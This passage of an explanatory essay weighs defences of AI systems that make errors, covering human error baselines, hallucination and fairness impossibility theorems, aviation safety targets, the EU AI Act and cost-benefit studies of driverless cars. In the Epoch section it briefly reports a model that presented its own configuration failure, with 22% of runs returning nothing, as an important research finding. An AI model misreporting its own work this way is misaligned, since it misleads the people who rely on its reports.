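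Counting only at-fault crashes can also mislead. Koopman and Widen imagine a robotaxi fleet that other drivers hit from behind twice as often as they hit human-driven cars, perhaps because the robotaxis brake for no visible reason. The law blames the driver behind every time, so the fleet has no at-fault crashes on its record despite being hit twice as often. They therefore want companies to have lower rates than human drivers of both at-fault crashes and crashes overall.

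Most people will never read either number. Koopman, in *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, predicts that the public will judge each crash by asking whether they would have avoided it themselves. His example is the Cruise robotaxi that ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023, after a human driver had knocked the person into its path. He lists five things the car did badly:

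- It accelerated towards someone who was still on the crossing.
- It did not react when the car in the next lane hit that person.
- It braked too late, though about as late as a human driver might have.
- Neither the car nor its support staff seem to have called the emergency services.
- After stopping, it set off again with the pedestrian trapped underneath.

People might forgive a human driver for some of the first four. Koopman thinks that no reasonable driver would have done the last, and that readers remember that one.

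He gives an extreme example of the idea, in which automated cars cut annual deaths from 40,000 to 40, but all 40 are horrific and look almost deliberate. The nature of those deaths would be a very weak reason to reject the cars, since they would save 39,960 lives a year. But there is some support for the prediction that crashes like these can end a company's driverless programme, because Cruise's ended after that one crash.

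### Machines crash in different ways

Koopman's prediction matters more if computers make mistakes that people do not. Jang compared the mix of crashes instead of their frequency. This method needs no mileage data, so it can include companies that publish none. Jang took 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024 that companies reported to the federal government and compared the driverless ones with a national sample of police-recorded crashes.

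Two types of crash made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. The first is a turn across another vehicle's path, typically a left turn in front of oncoming traffic. Its share of driverless crashes was 23% to 46% of its share of human crashes, depending on how serious a crash had to be to count. The second is a crash involving only one vehicle, such as running off the road or into a pole, for which the figure was 19% to 56%. Driverless cars were also far more likely to be stationary at impact. In collisions between vehicles on crossing paths, 20% of the driverless cars were stationary, compared with 0.4% of human-driven ones.

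A type of crash can make up a larger share of a fleet's crashes than of human drivers' crashes and still happen less often per mile. If a fleet has 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, the share has to be more than three times as large (1 ÷ 0.32) before that type happens more often per mile. Jang found no type that was over-represented under every definition. Crashes in reverse looked ten times too common on one count because companies often tow their own cars after trivial damage. When Jang counted only crashes in which the other vehicle was towed, the sample contained no crashes in reverse. Jang's sample covers several companies, so the threshold of three is only a rough guide. The comparison also doesn't settle whether risk has been transferred from one group of people to another, because it groups crashes by type and not by victim.

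The companies' own descriptions are also a weakness here. Among crashes where the form named a police agency, Jang's language model classified 46% as too minor to report to the police because the written account never mentioned the police. It made the same mistake for 18% of crashes in which an airbag had gone off.

The result for single-vehicle crashes still holds despite this, because the federal form separately records when a car hit a fixed object such as a pole or tree. Jang checked the model against those entries, and correcting its errors made the difference larger. No such record exists for turns across another vehicle's path. The model would have had to miss more than half of them to erase the difference, which seems unlikely. But when Jang ignored the descriptions and counted every crash that involved a left turn or a U-turn, the difference shrank, and it disappeared in the version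 that adjusted the human sample to match the roads and conditions where driverless cars operate.

### Human baselines outside driving

Drivers and their critics argue over which of several measured human rates to use. For most other AI work, the measurements are poor or missing. In *Position*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) drew up a checklist for human baselines and applied it to 115 baselines from tests of general-purpose models. According to *Position*, the methods behind the human scores are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support a firm comparison. Researchers still often announce that a model is "super-human".

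The appendix to *HumanVQA* (2026) covers 101 reports on tests of whether models understand images. Of these, 52 give no human baseline, and only one of the other 49 states how long its human participants had to answer. Without that detail, a reader cannot tell whether a model has beaten people who glanced at a chart for five seconds or people who studied it for two minutes. More broadly, *Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 AI tests and found that very few measured a model's abilities rigorously.

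Better reporting would not be difficult. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, says developers should state how many people took the test, how they were recruited and how their conditions differed from the model's. Developers without a human baseline should explain why they have none and justify what they used instead.

This objection defeats the argument wherever it applies, because without a sound human error rate, nobody knows whether the system makes fewer errors than people. People may not be better than the system, but anyone defending it has to measure the human error rate or find another defence.

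### A high average and a low floor

In November 2026, researchers at Google published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test that does include a human baseline. It has 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four, an original and three close variants. Every model answered every question six times.

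On a single try, the five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time. Kelly and colleagues then asked how often a model would get a whole group right on four tries at each of its four questions, or 16 correct answers in a row. For a question that the model answered correctly c times out of six, the chance that four tries drawn from those six are all correct is:

(number of ways to choose 4 from c) ÷ (number of ways to choose 4 from 6)

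A question scores 15 ÷ 15, or 100%, if all six answers are correct, but only 5 ÷ 15, or 33%, if one is wrong. The group's score is the product of its four questions' scores. By this measure the top five models averaged 86%. Small differences on a single try became large ones on consistency. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, for example, was 6.6 percentage points behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on consistency.

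The best models made fewer errors on a single try than people did, even though the choice of questions favoured the people. Kelly and colleagues picked questions that some model had failed, had four people try each one without calculators or other tools, and dropped those that more than one of the four got wrong. On the 136 questions that remained, people were right 90.8% of the time.

Nobody tested people for consistency. If someone with a score of 90.8% made errors at random, they would get 16 answers in a row right only 21% of the time. The same calculation gives about 60% for the top five models, but they reached 86% because their errors were concentrated on particular questions. People's errors are probably concentrated too, so their true figure could be far above 21%.

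That concentration affects who is harmed. Suppose two systems each misread 3% of the payslips that benefit claimants send in. One makes its errors at random, so a claimant whose payslip is misread in March will probably have it read correctly in April. The other always misreads payslips from the same few employers, so the same families lose money every month. The second system puts the risk on one group, and running it twice will not reveal the mistake. Across the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested, roughly half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

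People did worst on questions about arithmetic, rules and logic and best on questions about images, while the models did the reverse. Across 19 kinds of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. An official who checks a model's work most closely where colleagues usually slip will often be concentrating on questions the model tends to get right.

These figures are a poor guide to how often models fail in everyday use, because the pool contained only questions that at least one model had already answered incorrectly. *HumanSightBench* (2026), another collection of visual questions that are easy for people, is based on the principle that researchers should establish what people can solve independently of how models perform. A fair comparison of error rates would need questions chosen without regard to how difficult they are for people or models.

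### When part of the work is wrong

Most paid work can't be marked simply right or wrong, as answers to short questions can. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried to automate its own work by giving six models 11 tasks based on what its staff do, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

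That figure implies an error rate of 35% if we count requirements, but 100% if we count finished tasks, because Epoch would have rejected each one or sent it back for revision. An employer who has to find and fix the faulty third of the work cares about the second rate.

Some of the faults were hard to spot. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented those failures as an important discovery about the models it was testing, and a reader who saw only the write-up could have believed it.

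Epoch repeated the exercise with six newer models in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the standard for employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results. A high average across many tests therefore did not guarantee acceptable work.

The claim that AI makes fewer errors than people does not currently hold for these tasks, though Epoch compared the models with the standard it expects of its staff and did not measure how often their first drafts meet it. This can change quickly, one task at a time. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

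## The argument that no system can be perfect

When nobody can show that an AI system makes fewer errors than people, its defenders can still argue that every system makes some errors, so the existence of errors is no reason to reject this one. Isaac Ben-Israel made this argument in *The impossible standard we're setting for artificial intelligence*, a November 2026 opinion article in The Jerusalem Post. He wrote that requiring proof of absolute safety before anyone may deploy a learning system is "effectively a demand that the technology shouldn't advance". He argued that society accepted cars despite the deaths they cause, on condition that people kept trying to make them safer.

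Experience supports the claim that no system can be perfect, but it cannot show that the next system will also have faults. Theorems make the argument stronger. Mathematicians and computer scientists have proved, under stated assumptions, that certain language models must make some false statements, and that scores predicting what people will do must treat groups unequally.

### Why a calibrated language model states falsehoods

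A language model assigns probabilities to pieces of text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers adjust the model until its probabilities match a huge collection of text as closely as possible. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a model which does this well must sometimes hallucinate, meaning it produces plausible but false statements.

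Their theorem applies to calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when she gives a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, statements that a calibrated language model produces with a given probability appear in real text about that often on average.

The theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as what somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday. It makes four simplifying assumptions:

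- The training text contains no falsehoods, and each document contains at most one such fact.
- The model writes freely, without a question or other prompt.
- Plausible falsehoods vastly outnumber facts.
- Given the training text, all the plausible statements missing from it are equally likely to be true.

The proof then has three steps:

1. The training text leaves out some facts. A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates how many, using the share of the sample that appears exactly once. If 200 out of 1,000 statements about lunches appear only once, there is roughly a 20% chance that the next such statement anyone writes will be new.
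2. A calibrated model must therefore produce new statements about 20% of the time. If it only repeated its training text, it would be treating new lunches as impossible.
3. The model cannot tell which new statements are true, and nearly all of them are false. Nearly all of that 20% therefore consists of hallucinations.

In short:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small corrections

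The corrections are small when the training text is large and falsehoods far outnumber facts. The result assumes error-free training text, which makes it stronger, because real text contains mistakes that a model may repeat. It does not depend on the model's size or design.

Many facts fall outside the theorem, however, such as sums, which a model can work out from rules, and famous birthdays, which appear many times in its training data. Kalai and Vempala also found no statistical reason for models to invent the titles of academic articles, since most real titles appear in several places, yet models were notorious for doing so.

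### From judging statements to writing them

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to models that answer questions and may say "I don't know". It compared writing true statements with the easier task of recognising them.

Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors. Any language model can take it. The examiner marks a statement as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above a threshold, which is 1 divided by the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues proved that:

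error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in the test − (valid answers ÷ possible errors) − miscalibration

A model can fail the test in two ways. It may give a false statement a probability above the threshold, and so sometimes write that statement. It may also give true statements too little probability. Because it is calibrated, it must still produce low-probability statements about as often as they occur in real text, and most of the ones it produces will be false. The factor of 2 arises because each kind of failure affects only half of the test but counts in full toward the errors the model writes.

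A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". If a model misjudges 10% of the test and its miscalibration is 1%, it must give a false answer at least 18% of the time (20% − 0.5% − 1%). For facts with no pattern, the result matches the earlier theorem. If 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

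Developers train chatbots further before releasing them, partly to reduce such errors. Kalai and colleagues blame the remaining errors on the way developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers a model's score. Nine of the ten popular tests the researchers examined gave no credit for expressing uncertainty, and the tenth gave only partial credit.

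They propose that each test should state a confidence target, t, and deduct t ÷ (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then expects to score:

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

Answering raises a model's expected score only if p, its probability of being right, is greater than the target t. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model that is 80% sure would therefore lose one point on average by answering, while one that is 95% sure would gain half a point. Kalai and colleagues want the established tests to adopt this rule, because developers will not sacrifice a high place on the main rankings for a good score on a specialist test of honesty.

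The explanation that grading causes many hallucinations weakens the claim that they are unavoidable. If it is correct, developers can remove those errors by changing how they grade models.

### Fairness conditions that conflict

A second group of theorems concerns scores that predict, for example, whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a score used in American courts, and found that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups, because about the same share of black and white defendants with that rating went on to reoffend.

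Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both sides could be right. Let p be the base rate (the share of a group that reoffends), v the share of high-risk ratings that prove correct, and m the share of reoffenders whom the score misses. Then:

false-positive rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − v) ÷ v × (1 − m)

If two groups have the same v and the same m but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ. An invented example shows why:

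| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders rated high-risk | 300 | 120 |
| Others rated high-risk | 100 | 40 |
| High-risk ratings that prove correct | 75% | 75% |
| Reoffenders missed | 40% | 40% |
| Non-reoffenders rated high-risk | 20% | 5% |

Among people who would never reoffend, those in group A are four times as likely to get a high-risk rating as those in group B. A court could equalise the false-positive rates by rating 160 of group B's non-reoffenders as high-risk instead of 40. But then only 43% of the high-risk ratings in group B would be correct (120 out of 280), compared with 75% in group A.

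Chouldechova studied 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, where 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white ones reoffended. If the same share of people labelled high-risk reoffended in each group, and COMPAS missed the same share of reoffenders in each, those base rates would make the false-positive rate for black defendants 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. COMPAS actually missed a smaller share of black reoffenders than white ones, which widens the gap.

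*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores that express a probability. The paper sets three conditions. A score of 70%, for example, should mean a 70% chance of reoffending in both groups. People who go on to reoffend should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who do not. A score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or if both groups reoffend at the same rate. It can nearly meet all three only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the two rates are nearly equal.

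The theorem applies to judges and other human decision-makers too, so a court cannot avoid the conflict by abandoning the software. More accurate ratings can still narrow the gap in false-positive rates. If 95% of the high-risk ratings in the example were correct instead of 75%, the rates would fall to 3.2% and 0.8%. The rate in group A would still be four times as high, but the difference would affect far fewer people.

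### Demsetz and the comparison with an ideal

The economist Harold Demsetz gave the argument a more general form in his 1969 article "Information and Efficiency". He was answering Kenneth Arrow, who had argued that free markets invest too little in research. Demsetz called Arrow's method the "nirvana approach", in which a critic compares a real institution with an ideal one, finds that it falls short and concludes that it should be replaced, without checking whether any available replacement would do better. Demsetz wanted economists to compare real institutions with each other.

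Together with the theorems, this is a good reply to anyone who rejects a system merely because it makes errors. If every possible system would make some errors, the fact that one system makes them is no reason to prefer another. For instance, a critic of COMPAS who points to its unequal false-positive rates must say which of the conflicting conditions a court should give up.

Demsetz's objection also applies to defenders of AI. An operator who answers every complaint by saying nothing is perfect is comparing the system only with an ideal. Demsetz's method would require comparing it with every available option, including an improved version, a version that handles fewer cases and the procedure it replaced.

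### Why a lower bound does not justify a rate

The theorems show that some error rates cannot reach zero. Someone who wants to use a system that is wrong 12% of the time must still show that 12% is low enough for the job. If only 2% of the relevant facts appear exactly once in the training text, the theorem accounts for about two of those 12 percentage points. The rest have other causes, which developers may be able to fix.

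Kalai and colleagues give an example of an error that only looked like a basic limitation. When they asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts, instead of 1. DeepSeek-R1, a model from the same company that works through problems step by step, counts letters reliably.

Xu and colleagues proved in 2024 that any language model will hallucinate on infinitely many inputs, whatever its design or training. Suzuki, He and colleagues replied in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) that an infinite set of inputs can still have a tiny probability. For example, there are infinitely many questions longer than a million words, but hardly anybody asks one. They proved that enough good training data and a suitable method can bring the probability of a hallucination as close to zero as anyone likes. Their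 proof assumes nothing about the structure of language, so "enough" may be far more data than anyone could collect. But it shows that the theorem from Xu and colleagues cannot explain why a particular chatbot is often wrong.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, reached a less hopeful result about data in Kalai and Vempala's setting. They measured how often a model makes statements that are not in its training text, which they call innovation. A model that innovates will almost certainly hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated, and more training data alone will not prevent this. The two results are compatible. More data leaves fewer facts missing, which reduces the need for a model to go beyond its training text, but most of what it adds when it does so is still false.

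Das and Srivastava's result is narrower than it sounds because their setting has no notion of truth independent of the training data. Under their definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that Wikipedia would never contain, even if the statement is a correct sum. The result is a good guide to how models handle facts such as a person's birthday or what they ate for lunch, but a poor guide to how they handle anything they can work out or look up.

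### What changes when a system can abstain

A system can also avoid errors by abstaining, which means declining to answer or passing the case to someone else. Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding from their theorem that hallucination is inevitable, since further training can reduce it by making a model less well calibrated. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates because it answers only with a calculator and a database of answers to a fixed set of questions, and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

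OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the same research, compares two of the company's older models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| No answer | 1% | 52% |

Saying that no model is perfect would have been a poor defence of o4-mini's 75% error rate, because the same company soon cut that rate by about two thirds with gpt-5-thinking-mini, which gave almost as many right answers. But gpt-5-thinking-mini was still wrong on 54% of the questions it answered (26 out of 48), so it should have abstained more often.

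Developers can train models to say "I don't know" more often. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for this response during training significantly reduced wrong answers without severely damaging performance, particularly in larger models.

On some tests, recent models are good at declining to answer questions they would get wrong. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a collection of results from a company that tests AI models, includes a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model failed to answer correctly. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models have the lowest rate, 4%. The next lowest is 8%, for LFM3-1.7B, a very small model that probably answers far fewer questions correctly but usually declines to answer the rest.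 The most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.2, gets 79% of the questions right.

A system that always abstains makes no errors but is useless, so its operator has to decide how many cases it should answer. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) shows that the trade-off between errors and abstentions is unavoidable in some fields. In a sufficiently rich system of mathematics, no program can say "yes" to every statement that has a proof and "no" to every statement that has a disproof. A program that never gives a wrong answer must therefore abstain on some answerable questions. Simpler fields, such as arithmetic with addition alone, do not have this limit. The theorem concerns the worst case and does not predict how often a real chatbot will be wrong or abstain.

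The drawbacks of abstention depend on who takes over the cases. If a benefits agency's software passes half its cases to officials, the agency saves less money and some claimants wait longer, but fewer claimants lose money through a software error. That may well be a good trade, and agencies shouldn't reject it just because no software is perfect.

An operator can also use a system for a narrower purpose. According to Chouldechova, laws in Pennsylvania and Virginia let judges consider risk scores in sentencing, whereas the federal courts have a score meant to guide efforts to reduce reoffending. A false positive in sentencing may take away months of someone's freedom, while one in a support programme may only waste a place on a course. The fairness conditions conflict in the same way in both cases, but the harm is much smaller in the support programme. If no use of a system is good enough,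 the operator can decide not to use it.

### Commercial aviation

Commercial aviation has never been perfect either, because parts fail and pilots make mistakes. But regulators set stricter targets for more serious failures. A failure that noticeably increases the crew's workload should happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight-hours, and one that could seriously injure or kill a few people no more than about once in 10 million. The target for a failure that would probably destroy the aircraft is the one in a billion mentioned earlier.

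*Humans are very reliable agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that airlines operated about 40 million flights a year before the pandemic, with a handful of fatal crashes. If a handful means four, that is one in 10 million flights. A success rate of 99.9% would be excellent on most AI tests, but if one flight in a thousand crashed, there would be 40,000 crashes a year, or about 110 a day. Airlines would be imperfect at either rate, so a regulator cannot use the fact that no airline is perfect to decide which rate to accept.

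The comparison does not prove that AI systems could become as reliable as airliners. The numerical targets mainly concern equipment failures, which engineers can estimate from test data and limit with backup systems. For aircraft software, regulators instead require a rigorous development process, because nobody has a dependable way to calculate such low failure rates. Language models are even harder to analyse. This may be a good reason to keep them out of some jobs, but not to accept whatever error rate they have.

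### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act allows some risk to remain even in systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess claims for public benefits. Under Article 9, the provider must eliminate or reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible", and then add controls for the risks that it cannot eliminate. It must also test the system against measures and thresholds defined in advance. The remaining risk, both from each hazard and overall, must be "judged to be acceptable".

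Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" throughout the system's life, and the provider must state that level in the instructions for use. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults.

Neither article gives a number, and Article 9 does not say who decides whether the residual risk is acceptable. The provider runs the process, so it is the first to judge its own system. The stated accuracy figures help outsiders detect a problem, but real oversight needs a threshold set by someone other than the provider.

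These articles allow some risk to remain, so a provider cannot defend a system just by saying that errors are inevitable. The provider has to show that it could not feasibly have reduced the risk further and that the remaining risk is acceptable for the system's purpose.

The argument does succeed against anyone who insists on no errors. Only a system that answers from a fixed list or always abstains can meet that standard, so insisting on it in practice rules out deploying any other kind of system. That may be right for some uses, but people who demand it should defend it openly by comparing the system's errors with what would happen without the system.

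## The argument that the benefits outweigh the errors

An operator can admit that a system makes errors, some of which better engineering would have prevented, and still defend it by pointing to its benefits. A translation program that garbles one sentence in fifty may be well worth having in an emergency ward when doctor and patient share no language. The argument requires only that the program do more good than harm, not that it translate better than a human interpreter.

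### Expected values and the price of a life

Economists turn this argument into a calculation. Nobody knows in advance which benefits and harms will occur, so they multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results:

net benefit = expected benefit − expected harm

Suppose scheduling software saves a hospital $3 million a year in staff time, but has a 2% chance each year of a failure that would cost $40 million. The expected harm is $800,000 a year, so the net benefit is $2.2 million.

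American regulators include deaths in the same calculation by using a figure called the value of a statistical life. *Statement of Advocates Cathy Chase for Senate Commerce Driving Innovation Hearing*, testimony for a road safety group, gave it as $11.6 million for each life lost in a crash, and the Department of Transportation has since raised it. The figure is based on how much money people accept for taking small risks. If 10,000 workers each accept an extra $1,160 a year for a job that adds a one-in-10,000 chance of death each year, together they receive $11.6 million a year and on average one of them dies, though none of them has agreed to die for that amount.

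Courts use similar reasoning to decide who was negligent. In 1944 a barge in New York Harbor broke loose after a tug's crew had worked on its mooring lines, struck a tanker and sank. The barge's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner shared the blame. He reasoned that an owner must take a precaution if:

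burden of the precaution < probability of the accident × loss if it happens

He concluded that the owner should have kept someone on board during working hours.

The Hand test is stricter than a comparison of total benefit with total harm, because it applies to each precaution separately. Suppose the hospital could cut the chance of failure from 2% to 1% by spending $300,000 a year on a backup. The backup would prevent $400,000 of expected harm, so going without it would be negligent, even though the software's benefits outweigh its errors without the backup.

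Hand did not think judges could do the arithmetic. In a 1949 case he wrote that his rule applied "a quantitative test to an incommensurable subject-matter".

### The RAND study of driverless cars

The best-known calculation of this kind for AI is in *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. They compared three rules, under which driverless cars could go on sale once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. RAND's summary for general readers, *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), says Kalra and Groves considered 500 possible futures, which differed in factors such as how fast the cars improved and how fast people adopted them.

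In the long run, waiting for safer cars never saved lives. At best it made little difference, and at worst it led to more than half a million extra deaths. Over shorter periods the 10% rule still saved more lives "in nearly all conditions", according to a passage quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. RAND's summary describes two of the futures in detail:

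| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% better than people | Nearly perfect |
| Time until they drive 80% of miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

A simplified version of the model shows where these savings come from:

lives saved in a year = deaths without the cars × the cars' share of miles × their safety advantage

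If 40,000 people would otherwise die in crashes each year, self-driving cars that are 10% safer and drive 5% of the miles save 200 lives a year. Once they are 90% safer and drive 80% of the miles, they save 28,800 a year. Almost all the benefit comes decades after release. Releasing the cars early saves more lives mainly because it makes those larger savings come sooner, since the cars improve with the miles they drive and buyers get used to them.

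The result therefore depends on how much a delay in release slows the cars' later improvement and spread. Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that users supply the rates of improvement and spread, which the model does not predict. In *The Enemy of Good*, they accepted that waiting might cause few additional deaths if the cars could improve quickly without widespread use, but they thought such improvement implausible.

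### How RAND's assumptions have fared

Almost a decade later, Waymo's cars have improved a great deal without widespread use. They had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 271.3 million driverless miles, which is less than a hundredth of 1% of what Americans drive in a year. The cars were probably much safer than human drivers well before then. Kusano (2023) reported 80% fewer injury crashes over the first 7.14 million miles, but this was based on only about four crashes, so the true reduction could have been from about 50% to 95%. Jang notes that the same cars had 55% fewer police-reported crashes, so whether they would have passed a 75% test in 2023 depends on which crashes the regulator counted.

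Waymo did some of its learning before the public could ride in its cars. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million automated miles around Phoenix, most of them with a trained driver ready to take over. When the driver took over, engineers simulated what would have happened otherwise and studied the simulated collisions along with the real ones. Such testing puts other road users at risk, as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) points out, and a safety driver did not prevent Uber's fatal crash in 2018.

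It is less clear how much the cars learned from carrying passengers. Waymo's rate was about 0.6 injury crashes per million miles over the first 7.14 million and 0.67 over the whole 271.3 million. The early figure is very uncertain and the company has since moved into new cities, so this doesn't show that learning stopped. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) gives a much more favourable trend, from 57 crashes of any kind per million miles in 2023 to under six in 2026. But the IIHS data, which include minor contacts, average only 7.4 for 2021 to 2024, so the starting figure of 57 probably reflects a small or unusual sample.

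RAND's defenders can reply that Waymo improved by running a driverless service, which a strict 75% rule would have banned until the cars had met it. That is fair, but Waymo's city-by-city expansion resembles neither of the futures in the table. Regulators can also make expansion conditional. The *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* from San Francisco's county transport authority (SFCTA) proposes that companies move through permit stages as they demonstrate good performance, and that regulators can send them back to an earlier stage. Almost any release looks good compared with a 20-year ban, but supporters of immediate sale to everyone also have to justify the extra risk of skipping the permit stages.

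Other assumptions in *The Enemy of Good*, which was published when expectations for automated cars were high, are also out of date. *Scenarios for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles in Europe* (2025) found that studies from before 2019 predicted earlier availability of highly automated cars than more recent studies did. With slower adoption, fewer people lose out during a short wait, although a delay at the start could still push back every later stage.

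In RAND's early-release example, road deaths rise as travel grows without driverless cars. According to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*, deaths reached 42,721 in 2022 but fell to an estimated 36,640 in 2025, slightly below the 2016 level that RAND started from. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* reports a further 2.5% drop in the first half of 2026. Delaying driverless cars leads to fewer additional deaths when fewer people die in ordinary cars.

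RAND's summary also states that human error causes more than 90% of crashes. Koopman (2023) told Congress that a similar figure, 94%, was incorrect. Even an accurate figure would be little help in estimating how many crashes automation prevents, because computers make mistakes of their own. Koopman mentioned driverless cars that had run over pressurized fire hoses and dragged downed power lines along the street.

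### Proving a small advantage

A regulator can't apply a 10% rule until someone establishes that a car is 10% safer, and Kalra admitted in RAND's summary that there was no accepted way to do that. Kalra and Paddock had already shown in *Driving to Safety* that a fleet might need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate its record on deaths and injuries.

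Small safety advantages take much more driving to prove than large ones. If humans have about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive more than 10 billion miles, over 35 times Waymo's total, before a 10% reduction could be distinguished from chance. Injury crashes are far more common, so a 10% reduction in those would take roughly 100 million miles to detect. A regulator who adopted the 10% rule would have to either trust simulations and the company's own tests or allow enough driving to find out whether the cars met it.

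Analysts also have to measure the benefit per mile that a passenger travels, not per mile driven. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. If exactly half were empty everywhere, moving someone one mile would take two miles of driving. Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles driven would become 1.34 per million passenger miles, against 3.77 for a private car that is never empty. The reduction would be 64% instead of 82%. The same correction would lower the IIHS figure from 68% to 36%. The remaining benefit is much smaller and depends on the trip being replaced, since an Uber driver also covers empty miles between fares.

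### When one rare failure outweighs many small gains

Expected-value reasoning can also count against a system that performs well every day. Suppose a company's software makes 1,000 fewer errors a year than its staff used to, and each error costs $1,000. The software saves $1 million a year. But every office uses the same software, so a single fault could affect all of them at once. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of such a fault, and it would cost $2 billion, the sum becomes:

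1,000 × $1,000 − 0.001 × $2,000,000,000 = −$1,000,000

The software has an expected loss of $1 million a year, even though it makes fewer errors than the staff did in almost every year. Its errors are correlated, while the staff's were largely independent, so a clerk who misread a rule harmed only the people at one desk.

The company can count the 1,000 avoided errors within a year, but it can hardly observe the one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster. The benefits would equal the expected harm if the true chance were one in 2,000. Whether the chance is one in 1,000 or one in 2,000, the company would have about a 99% chance of seeing no disaster over ten years. Ten years without a disaster are therefore almost no evidence that the benefits outweigh the risk.

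The company's own calculation is more favourable still, because bankruptcy limits what it can lose. If it has only $100 million to lose, its expected loss is $100,000 a year, while it keeps the full $1 million in savings. Its customers or the public would bear the other $1.9 billion.

### Michigan's MiDAS and Australia's Robodebt

A policy passes a benefit-cost test if the winners gain more than the losers lose. In the test's modern form, which economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks introduced in 1939, the winners must be able to compensate the losers but do not have to do so. The lack of compensation may not matter much for a passenger who chooses a robotaxi, because the same person gets the ride and takes the risk. It matters far more when a government automates the search for benefit fraud, because the state gets the savings while claimants suffer from the errors.

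Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. It looked for mismatches between what claimants and employers had reported and, until August 2015, could issue fraud findings without any official reading the case. One of its methods was to spread a worker's earnings evenly over a quarter of the year. If someone earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other eight weeks, MiDAS would assign $500 of earnings to each of the 13 weeks and wrongly find unreported income in the last eight.

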